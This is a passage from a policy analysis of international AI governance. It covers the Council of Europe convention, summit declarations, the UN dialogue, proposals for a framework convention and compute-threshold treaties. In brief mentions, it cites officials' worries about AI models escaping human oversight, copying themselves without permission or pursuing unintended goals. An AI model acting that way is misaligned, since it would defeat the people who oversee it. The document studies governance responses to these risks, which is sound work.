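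The convention could also help governments that have no AI law. The Council has published a voluntary method, called HUDERIA, for assessing AI's effects on human rights, and 30 countries took part in a training session on it in June 2025. Uruguay signed the convention that September, and Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea are among the states that have shown interest in becoming observers.

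The case for a legal minimum is sound but limited. It is strongest for decisions that governments make about individuals with the help of AI. It is much weaker for companies, because each state can decide how to treat them, and the minimum hardly covers the training of frontier models. A party can also leave easily, with about three months' notice.

### Could it carry protocols on advanced AI?

China is the largest obstacle. It took no part in the negotiations, so it cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join, but only with the consent of every party and a two-thirds majority in the Committee, so a single party could keep China out. Hoxtell calls the convention open to any state, but this is true only in that any state could be invited. The preamble speaks of cooperation with states that "share the same values", and the parties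 seem unlikely to all agree that China does. China also has little reason to ask for an invitation, since others wrote the text partly with its exclusion in mind.

The Council's cybercrime convention shows how widely such a treaty can spread, but also its limits. It had 76 parties in 2024, according to ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024), so at least thirty were from outside the Council. But China, Russia, India, Egypt and Indonesia had stayed out. ICT4Peace attributes this to states wanting a say in negotiating the treaties they join. Dissatisfaction over this eventually led to new negotiations at the UN, which produced a second cybercrime treaty in 2024.

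The UN treaty brought in China, at least as a signatory, along with Britain, France, Iran and Saudi Arabia. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, reports in *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* that the treaty has three of the forty ratifications it needs and that the United States has not signed. FIRE also warns that the treaty will help repressive governments pursue their critics abroad. Wider negotiations brought in the states missing from the first treaty, but more than two decades later and with a text that some human rights defenders consider dangerous.

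A second obstacle is that only Council members vote in the Committee of Ministers, so Canada, Japan and the United States would have no vote on adopting a protocol. The Americans shaped the convention without a vote, so this need not rule out a protocol. But it would be strange to set limits this way for an industry whose leading companies are mostly American.

As things stand, a protocol capping the training of frontier models would bind neither the United States nor China. Developers in both countries could keep training while the members restrained their own developers, which are mostly behind. In terms of the ten-state example, the members would be well below the tipping point and would have no trade measures to draw other states in.

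Rules on products are more promising. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could adopt a protocol requiring safety tests before release and prompt reports of serious incidents. American and Chinese developers would have to comply to sell in those markets, much as tanker owners meet the standards of the ports they visit. This would work best if the members wrote the same tests into their laws, because a developer might skip one small market but not all of them. But those governments could make the same agreement without the convention, and the protocol would not cover unreleased models.

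## AI summit declarations and the United Nations dialogue

No protocol to the Council of Europe convention would currently bind the United States or China, but the two governments have both endorsed two declarations on AI. Neither declaration created legal duties, though that alone doesn't make them useless. The resolution that governments passed in Vienna in 1985 bound nobody either, and the Montreal Protocol followed thirty months later. The resolution gave the UN Environment Programme a mandate to negotiate, set a target date and laid out a programme of shared scientific work, and a declaration on AI could do the same.

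### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made mild promises to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write their own domestic policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. On frontier AI, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" through existing international bodies, but did not call for negotiations on rules.

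The UK summit did not aim to produce binding regulation, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted governments to understand AI before they regulated it, so he announced that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel. The panel produced the International AI Safety Report.

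Sunak said in his closing speech that a serious strategy "has to begin with engaging all the world's leading AI powers" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). But China did not attend the second day, which Britain had reserved for countries "with shared values". The summit's most practical business took place that day, when ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing models before release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

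The same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also reproduces a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the statement, according to MLex (2024).

The ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration and came closer than any other summit text to ordering work on limits. The ministers named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before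 the next summit, in France.

The British and South Korean governments also announced commitments by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The commitments, set out in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but fairly strict. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating which risks it would treat as intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

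These companies have promised more than any government has, but each sets its own thresholds, and no outside body can enforce them. Under the commitments, the thresholds should also align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined. No agreement yet sets such a threshold for frontier AI, but if governments adopted one in a protocol, the companies would already have promised to follow it. At least twelve developers have published frameworks since the Seoul summit, and lawmakers have begun to use them as a reference.

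### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the deadline for the ministers' proposals on thresholds. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not mention them. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, and the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs and energy. For example, the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and some of them launched a platform for public-interest AI projects.

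Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the declaration in Paris, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States did not, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. Britain, which had hosted the first summit fifteen months earlier, also declined, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

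Declarations are quick to produce. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission told member governments in November 2024 that it meant to endorse the Paris texts as a "non-binding instrument". The Commission submitted the final version eleven weeks later, whereas the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention two years after its adoption.

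The United States and Britain returned for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including China and Russia, as endorsing the declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations in the days after the summit, so some governments evidently joined late.

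The New Delhi declaration had to suit all these governments, and it requires very little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety." The signatories "take note" of several voluntary projects, including a charter on access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. They set no date for another summit and did not assign anyone to draft a text. Companies also made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026).

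| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support a research network on frontier AI safety |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Cooperate on the science of AI safety |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris |
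| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | Continue cooperating on voluntary projects |

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN process has a fixed place in an international organisation. In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text of 2024, governments promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly set up both by resolution in 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to negotiate.

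The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve as individuals and not for their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the panel published a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the experts had only three months to write it.

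The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than sixty ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). It produced a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary records what people said, so no government has to accept it. Its main themes were unequal access to AI, the protection of human rights and children, and cooperation. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

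Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. This matters for any treaty, because most UN members have no frontier developers to restrain and want access more than limits. The parties to the ozone treaty met a similar demand by creating the Multilateral Fund. The UN is planning an AI fund, but Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

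Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Baerbock said finding agreement among the Assembly's 193 states was "almost impossible" and urged groups of willing countries to act first. That week the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of heads of state, UN leaders and company executives, but its task is to widen access and build trust, not to regulate. Researchers and campaign groups have no seats on it, and some objected in an open letter.

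UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Geneva that a future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". He also pointed out that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, although armies use the same models and chips.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that nations must agree that humans will always keep control. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) dates the summit to 27–28 November 2027.

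10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third could fairly easily become treaty duties, because an inspector can check whether a company reported an incident or let the experts in. The first is an aim that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote in a letter to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* also quotes the institute as "highly uncertain" about whether AI will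 outrun human control.

Burnham's office did not say whether the compact would be binding. The name suggests it would not be, if the Global Digital Compact is a guide. The G20 set a similar precedent in 2019, when its members adopted AI principles that *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes as non-binding. But Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and Guterres that "we need a new multi-national treaty", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

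The G20 is still a sensible forum. It includes the United States and China, and most of the other countries with leading AI developers belong to it directly or through the EU. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a member. The institute is due to publish proposals for international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so members will have something specific to discuss.

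The American position is the largest obstacle. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post by President Trump saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He softened a little in early November, when Reuters reported him saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The United States is more willing to cooperate on defence. In September Burnham announced a partnership with Washington to use AI to protect critical infrastructure from attack, as Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports.

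China has been more supportive of international governance, in general terms. It issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Both appear in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which was led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, with contributions from many Chinese companies and institutes. The contributors want a system centred on the UN and criticise technology export controls as zero-sum thinking. The report is not government policy, and neither it nor China's endorsements of summit declarations commit Beijing to binding limits on its own developers.

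The United States and China therefore disagree about the forum as well as the rules. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap between them. An agreement at the UN would suit China, but the United States would probably not join, so the G20 is one of the few forums where both might sign.

### A mandate, a date and shared science

None of these texts contains a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Seoul ministers' plan on thresholds came closest, and their "ambition" to have proposals ready was hardly vaguer than the 1985 Vienna conference's wording, "if possible in 1987". But the Vienna conference gave the job to a named official, Mostafa Tolba, whose organisation had the staff to keep working whoever hosted the next meeting, while the Seoul ministers only planned to "collaborate" with companies and researchers. Each AI summit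 has had a new host and new themes, and when the Paris text left out the thresholds, no organisation was responsible for reviving them.

The General Assembly could give the Dialogue, or a new committee, a mandate to negotiate an AI treaty. It decides by vote, and it started the talks on a UN tax convention over the objections of many rich countries. But the United States and China would still need to join the treaty, and an Assembly vote cannot make them.

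Most dates on the AI calendar are for meetings, but Burnham has attached a text to his date for the Manchester Compact. Twelve months is a short time to negotiate one. The ozone negotiators took only nine months from the opening of formal talks in Geneva to the Montreal Protocol, but they already had four years of drafts. Burnham concedes that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. Thirty-seven months have passed since the Bletchley summit, seven more than governments took between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

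The AI process is strongest on shared science. The International AI Safety Report was published in an interim version for Seoul and in full in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries. A second edition followed in 2026. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to use the report to "guide and align" their policies. Bengio's role in both the report and the UN panel should help keep the two consistent.

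At Würzburg in 1987, ozone scientists estimated how much ozone the world would lose under each of nine possible limits. AI scientists cannot offer negotiators similar estimates, because nobody has a model that predicts how much a given limit on developers would reduce risk. The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and by design recommends no policies, and the experts behind it disagree about how likely or how near the worst outcomes are.

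The tests that might fill this gap are immature. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the problems in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and no one can foresee every dangerous ability to test for. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Results are also hard to interpret. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well may not be dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

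One researcher they cite, Righetti, suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI's help. The trial would presumably have to use harmless stand-ins. Governments could agree in advance which results would justify pausing a model's development. This would be closer to the Würzburg exercise than another general assessment, because the sides would have less room to dispute what the findings meant.

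The ozone and AI cases also differ in access to data. CFC producers sat on the ozone committee, but AI developers, who know the most about their unreleased models, have promised only to share information with their home governments "as appropriate". An international panel has no right to see that information.

### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters of the declarations see them as preparation for firmer rules. Turobov analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a contest between rivals, even as relations among the members worsened. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Geneva meeting a rare opportunity while other channels for cooperation are closing. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the Dialogue to continue. Supporters expect that governments that keep meeting will be ready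 to negotiate when an accident or a new finding makes them want to, as the ozone negotiators were when the Antarctic hole appeared.

The opposing view is that governments use declarations to look active while avoiding commitments. Scholefield and her co-authors report that many researchers consider existing efforts insufficient because these rely on voluntary promises or broad principles, while other high-risk industries face much stricter oversight.

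If declarations were steadily preparing the way for a treaty, later texts should be more precise than earlier ones, as they were for acid rain in Europe. The AI declarations became more precise only once, when the Seoul ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories about what would make a model dangerous. The Paris text then dropped the subject, and the New Delhi text dropped the word "risk". Turobov's finding is weak evidence for the hopeful view, since diplomats rarely describe their own governments as rivals in a joint statement. The main gains since Seoul have come outside the declarations, in the scientific reports, the testing institutes and the companies' safety frameworks.

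The claim that declarations replaced a treaty is also weak because it assumes that a treaty was available. The American negotiators at the Council of Europe would accept binding rules only for governments' own use of AI, and a year later the United States would not sign even the mild Paris statement. The summits may have made inaction more comfortable, but they probably didn't cause it. The abandoned work on risk thresholds is a better reason for complaint. In Seoul, 27 governments were willing to start defining severe risk, but no one continued the work.

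The G20 could avoid this in Manchester by adding one paragraph to its declaration. The paragraph could ask a named body to draft binding rules on incident reports and independent checks, based on the existing scientific reports, and set a deadline. Members would not have to promise in advance to accept the result, and Japan made no such promise in 1985. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block the paragraph.

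## Proposals for an AI framework convention, and the alternatives

Researchers have written most of the detailed plans for an AI treaty, but in September 2026 some governments took up the idea. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI, which 22 leaders endorsed. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa among them, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that later that week Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told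 the UN General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards".

### Four plans for a framework

Singapore's plan is the least detailed. Balakrishnan wants rigorous testing by developers before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to step in when a system misbehaves. Governments could start with comparable testing methods and quick reports of serious incidents while they disagree about the rest. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a pause. This framework would therefore not begin with a limit on development.

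Villalobos and Maas propose much stricter opening duties. Their convention would cover banned uses, shared science, safety standards, benefit-sharing, joint research and emergency response. From the first day it would set "clear red lines" where states already agree, such as bans on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse. An international institution would check compliance immediately. If governments refused such checks, the treaty should at least set up a basic system that the Conference of the Parties could develop without a new protocol.

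The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, "perhaps even within set time periods", and the parties could add subjects as new problems appeared. To encourage states to join and comply, members could make compliance a condition of access to their markets or to some of the benefits of AI.

The weak point is the claim that states already agree. Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can support that goal without accepting any ban. The ban on long-range planning also shows how quickly a red line can go out of date. In 2024 such planning was largely a worry about future systems. By late 2026 companies were selling AI agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Depending on how negotiators defined planning, the ban could now cover products in everyday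 use.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, asks less of states at the start. Its framework would contain an objective ("beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI), a set of principles and a Conference of the Parties. The paper advises leaving most other institutions to the protocols so that governments can sign quickly. It lists nine possible protocols, on subjects such as access to AI, sharing its economic gains, military use, concentration of power and extremely persuasive AI.

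They work out only one of these in detail, a protocol on public safety, which they would negotiate early because the harm could be catastrophic and could come within a few years. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world:

- if the risk is negligible, there are no common rules;
- if it is manageable, everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence that meets global standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model;
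- if it is tolerable, only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system;
- if it is unacceptable, nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve.

A council of governments would decide how much risk to tolerate, and a scientific commission would judge how much risk each type of system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power as an example, where plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. If scientists disagreed about a system's risk, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate.

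Separating the political question from the scientific one is a good idea, because governments would not have to renegotiate the treaty whenever a new model appeared. But it assumes that scientists can estimate a model's risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are in their infancy. The joint laboratory would be even harder to achieve, because American and Chinese companies would have to give up their most advanced work to a body they did not control. Finke warns that such a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any single state, which is a reason for governments not to create it.

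The 2025 report of the World Internet Conference, written largely by Chinese institutes, proposes that the General Assembly first give a UN platform a mandate to coordinate the work of existing bodies, set standards and carry out some oversight. The platform could then "gradually establish" binding duties for states through international conventions, and a footnote gives the climate framework convention as an example. The report also proposes that companies carry out standard risk assessments and share the results. The plan could start quickly because the Assembly can create a platform by vote, without ratification by national parliaments. But the report doesn't set a date for the first convention or specify what it should cover.

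| Plan | Scope | Duties from the first day | Protocols | How parties would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Maas | Most international AI issues | Red lines and checks on compliance | A list that parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates | Left open |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Benefits, global risks and decisions about AI's future | Principles and regular meetings | Nine possible subjects, public safety among the first | A council under the safety protocol, voting rule left open |
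| World Internet Conference | Safety, development and fair access | None binding | Conventions later, with no list | Assembly mandate, then broad consensus |
| Singapore, as told by CNA | Safeguards against loss of control, misuse and social upheaval | Not yet worked out | None named | Left open, but with a real role for every country |

None of the plans settles how the parties would vote. This is a serious gap, because the lack of a voting rule has caused trouble in the climate talks.

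### What became of the nanotechnology proposal

Legal scholars have recommended a framework convention for a new technology before, in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (Kenneth Abbott, Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester, *Environmental Law Reporter*, 2006). Nanotechnology uses materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The case for a framework was much the same as it is for AI, because the technology was spreading quickly, nobody knew how harmful it would be, and specific rules seemed premature.

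Governments never negotiated the convention and instead worked through existing bodies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set up a working party on the safety of manufactured nanomaterials in 2006, and the International Organization for Standardization developed common terms and test methods. The European Union added rules on nanomaterials to its existing laws on cosmetics and chemicals.

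It is hard to call this a failure, since no disaster forced governments to act and ordinary chemical regulation could deal with most of the products. But the precedent does show that uncertainty about a technology is not enough to start treaty talks. The prospects for an AI treaty are better, because governments themselves are now proposing a framework and many experts fear catastrophic harm. Still, governments that do not want a treaty can again argue that existing arrangements are enough, in this case the summits, testing institutes and standards bodies.

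### Thirty months of AI progress

The main objection to using the two-step method for AI is that it is slow. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If the trend held for thirty months, the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the length would double 8.3 times, making the tasks about 320 times longer. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, which would grow to more than four years of full-time work.

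This is an illustration, not a forecast. The trend could slow, and the result is very sensitive to the rate; if each doubling took twice as long, the growth would be 18-fold. A model that handles longer tasks also doesn't become more dangerous in the same proportion. But the contrast with ozone would remain after any reasonable correction. At its 1983 rate of growth, production of the two main CFCs would have risen by only 18% between Vienna and Montreal, and the negotiators of 1987 were regulating the same chemicals as in 1985. The AI systems that negotiators had in mind when they signed a framework could be obsolete before they finished the protocol.

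Finke draws the same contrast and concludes that limits should come first, the reverse of the order in Vienna. Under Finke's plan, a cap on the computing power used to train a model would apply from the start. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

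When a framework contains no limits, a government that opposes limits can drag out the protocol talks and lose nothing. If the order were reversed and a cap were already in force, that government would have to help settle the conditions to get the cap raised. The five-year expiry weakens this incentive, because the government could also simply wait. Finke notes that developers who expected a cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of development. The larger difficulty is that governments would have to agree on a cap first, and a framework is meant to let them postpone such disputes.

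Rapid progress in AI also makes some rules go out of date faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents or to let inspectors into a data centre still works when models improve, but a fixed cap on computation gradually covers less of what it was meant to stop, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. The treaty's designers therefore need to reach the first protocol quickly and be able to change its numerical thresholds quickly afterwards.

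### Ways to shorten the wait

Governments could negotiate the framework and its first protocol together, as they did for conventional weapons in 1980. Researchers have already drafted treaty texts and outlined a safety protocol, so negotiators would have something to work from. The risk is that the harder text delays the easier one, as the unfinished annex is delaying the Pandemic Agreement. It would be better to draft the two side by side and let governments sign whichever is ready. The ozone negotiators did this, which is a large part of why the Montreal Protocol came only thirty months after the Vienna Convention.

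Once governments have signed, they can save more time by applying the treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Governments applied world trade rules provisionally for almost half a century. Provisional application could have saved up to fifteen months under the Montreal Protocol and more than seven years under the Kyoto Protocol.

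Governments have reason to be wary of provisional application, which lets ministers accept duties before their parliaments have voted and can be expensive. Russia signed a 1994 treaty on energy investment, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators relied on that provisional application when they ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty, so provisional application suits duties that a government can carry out by itself, such as warning other governments about an incident or sharing the results of its own tests. Limits on companies usually need a national law, which provisional application does not supply.

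Once the protocol takes effect, it would help to have the numbers in a technical annex that a majority can change. Parties to the ozone treaty similarly tighten their limits through adjustments that need no ratification. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, two-thirds of the parties voting can add a species to the main lists. The change takes effect after ninety days, except for states that formally opt out.

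Even these procedures are slow compared with AI progress. The ozone adjustments took eight to ten months to bind the parties, and on METR's trend the length of tasks AI can complete would grow five- to sevenfold in that time. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty to ban dangerous AI, want the parties to review its computing threshold at least once a year, during which the trend implies tenfold growth. Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers argue for a review as often as "every couple of months". A conference of nearly 200 states cannot work at that pace, so the parties would have to delegate. Scholefield and colleagues would let national AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold.

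The United States and China would be reluctant to let a majority of other countries, or a panel of officials, decide how large a model their companies may train. One compromise would copy the original Montreal voting rule, which required the majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. In an AI treaty, the majority would have to include states with at least half of the frontier computing power. The United States has most of that power, so it would have a veto, but China, with a much smaller share, would not. Neither is likely to join without a veto, so the rule would probably have to require the consent of both. To keep a veto from blocking reductions in the threshold, negotiators could include a schedule that lowers it automatically unless the parties vote to stop it, like the final 50% cut in the 1987 Protocol.

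Dated mandates are the least demanding of these devices, and governments recently considered one. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on a protocol on autonomous weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a mandate for twenty-five days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol due at that year's annual meeting. The next month the parties to the weapons convention chose a looser two-year mandate instead.

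The seven states' plan had a date, a subject, a meeting schedule and a text to start from, and it still failed to get through a consensus body. A date is therefore much more useful in the framework, where governments accept it once, as part of a larger bargain, and no state can block it later. The framework should also settle what happens if the parties miss the date. It could, for example, require them to vote on the latest draft. A state that disliked the result could still refuse to ratify it, but could no longer stop the others from adopting a text.

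If the main governments wanted a protocol, these devices together might cut the time from framework to working protocol to a year or two, but they would not persuade an unwilling government. Whatever form governments choose, a limit also needs exceptions, terms that poorer states accept as fair, and something inspectors can measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the tools for metering computing power are not yet good enough for a treaty.

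### A single treaty with limits

Governments could skip the framework and write the limits into one treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an annotated draft of such a treaty, for governments that have decided nobody should yet build AI far beyond human ability. According to the paper, the draft includes many of the necessary mechanisms, but governments would probably divide them among several agreements in practice. The draft also leaves details such as inspection procedures for later, as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did. Under that treaty, each country negotiated its own inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even a treaty with limits from the start would therefore need a second, more technical round of negotiation.

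Treaty proposals differ on where to set the limit. Scholefield and colleagues compare several that regulate models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| Proposal | Rules begin at | Stricter step |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty on dangerous AI | 10²¹ operations | A related plan by the same two allows work above 10²⁴ only in one international body |
| Tolga Bilge's treaty on AI safety and cooperation | 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may go higher, and nobody may pass 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
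| Robert Trager and colleagues' certification plan | 10²⁴ | |
| The campaign group PauseAI's treaty | 10²⁵ | |

The highest starting threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, so most of these proposals would regulate models that the EU does not treat as especially risky. The thresholds differ partly because the proposals have different aims, since a threshold for a safety check can be lower than one for a ban, and partly because it is uncertain how much computation makes a model dangerous. A treaty that fixed the wrong number could be hard to amend.

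A few governments can quickly negotiate a treaty with specific limits if all of them want it. Finke discusses the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size and guns of warships, including ships not yet built. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed on it in February 1922, less than three months after their conference opened. All five wanted to avoid paying for an arms race. But navies got round the restrictions or broke them, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

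The main powers could agree on an AI cap just as quickly if they came to fear the race itself more than losing it. The draft superintelligence agreement depends on that change of mind. For now, it is useful mainly because governments would have a text ready if an accident or a discovery changed their minds.

### Duties that wait for a trigger

A treaty could also contain limits that take effect only when a danger condition is met. A government that doubts the risk can accept such a treaty more easily, because it expects the limits never to apply. The leaders who signed the September statement want a mild form of this, in which governments would meet to talk once a capability threshold is crossed.

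Scholefield and colleagues call their own proposal a "conditional" treaty, but most of its duties would apply from the start to every model above a computing threshold:

- public institutes, with deep access to the model, would test it at intervals during development;
- accredited private firms could check the developer's security and its management of risk;
- cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation they used;
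- inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would track sales of AI chips.

Only the pause is conditional, taking effect if the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk. The governments concerned would then have to make sure that its development stopped. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part. An international research body would get no exemption, unlike the joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

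The best feature of this plan is that the checks start early. The trigger only works if someone is watching for it, and governments that waited for the threshold before hiring inspectors would lose years. Governments also don't need to agree now on how dangerous AI is, only on which findings would justify a pause, and they can do that even if each side expects the other to be proved wrong.

The plan depends heavily on who makes the finding. Researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's companies, and each government would have to trust the other's officials to stop a national champion. In early 2025 China did not yet have an official institute of this kind, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between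 them. International inspectors would help, but mainly with facilities and chips. They could more easily establish that a company had trained a very large model than that the model was dangerous.

### National pledges

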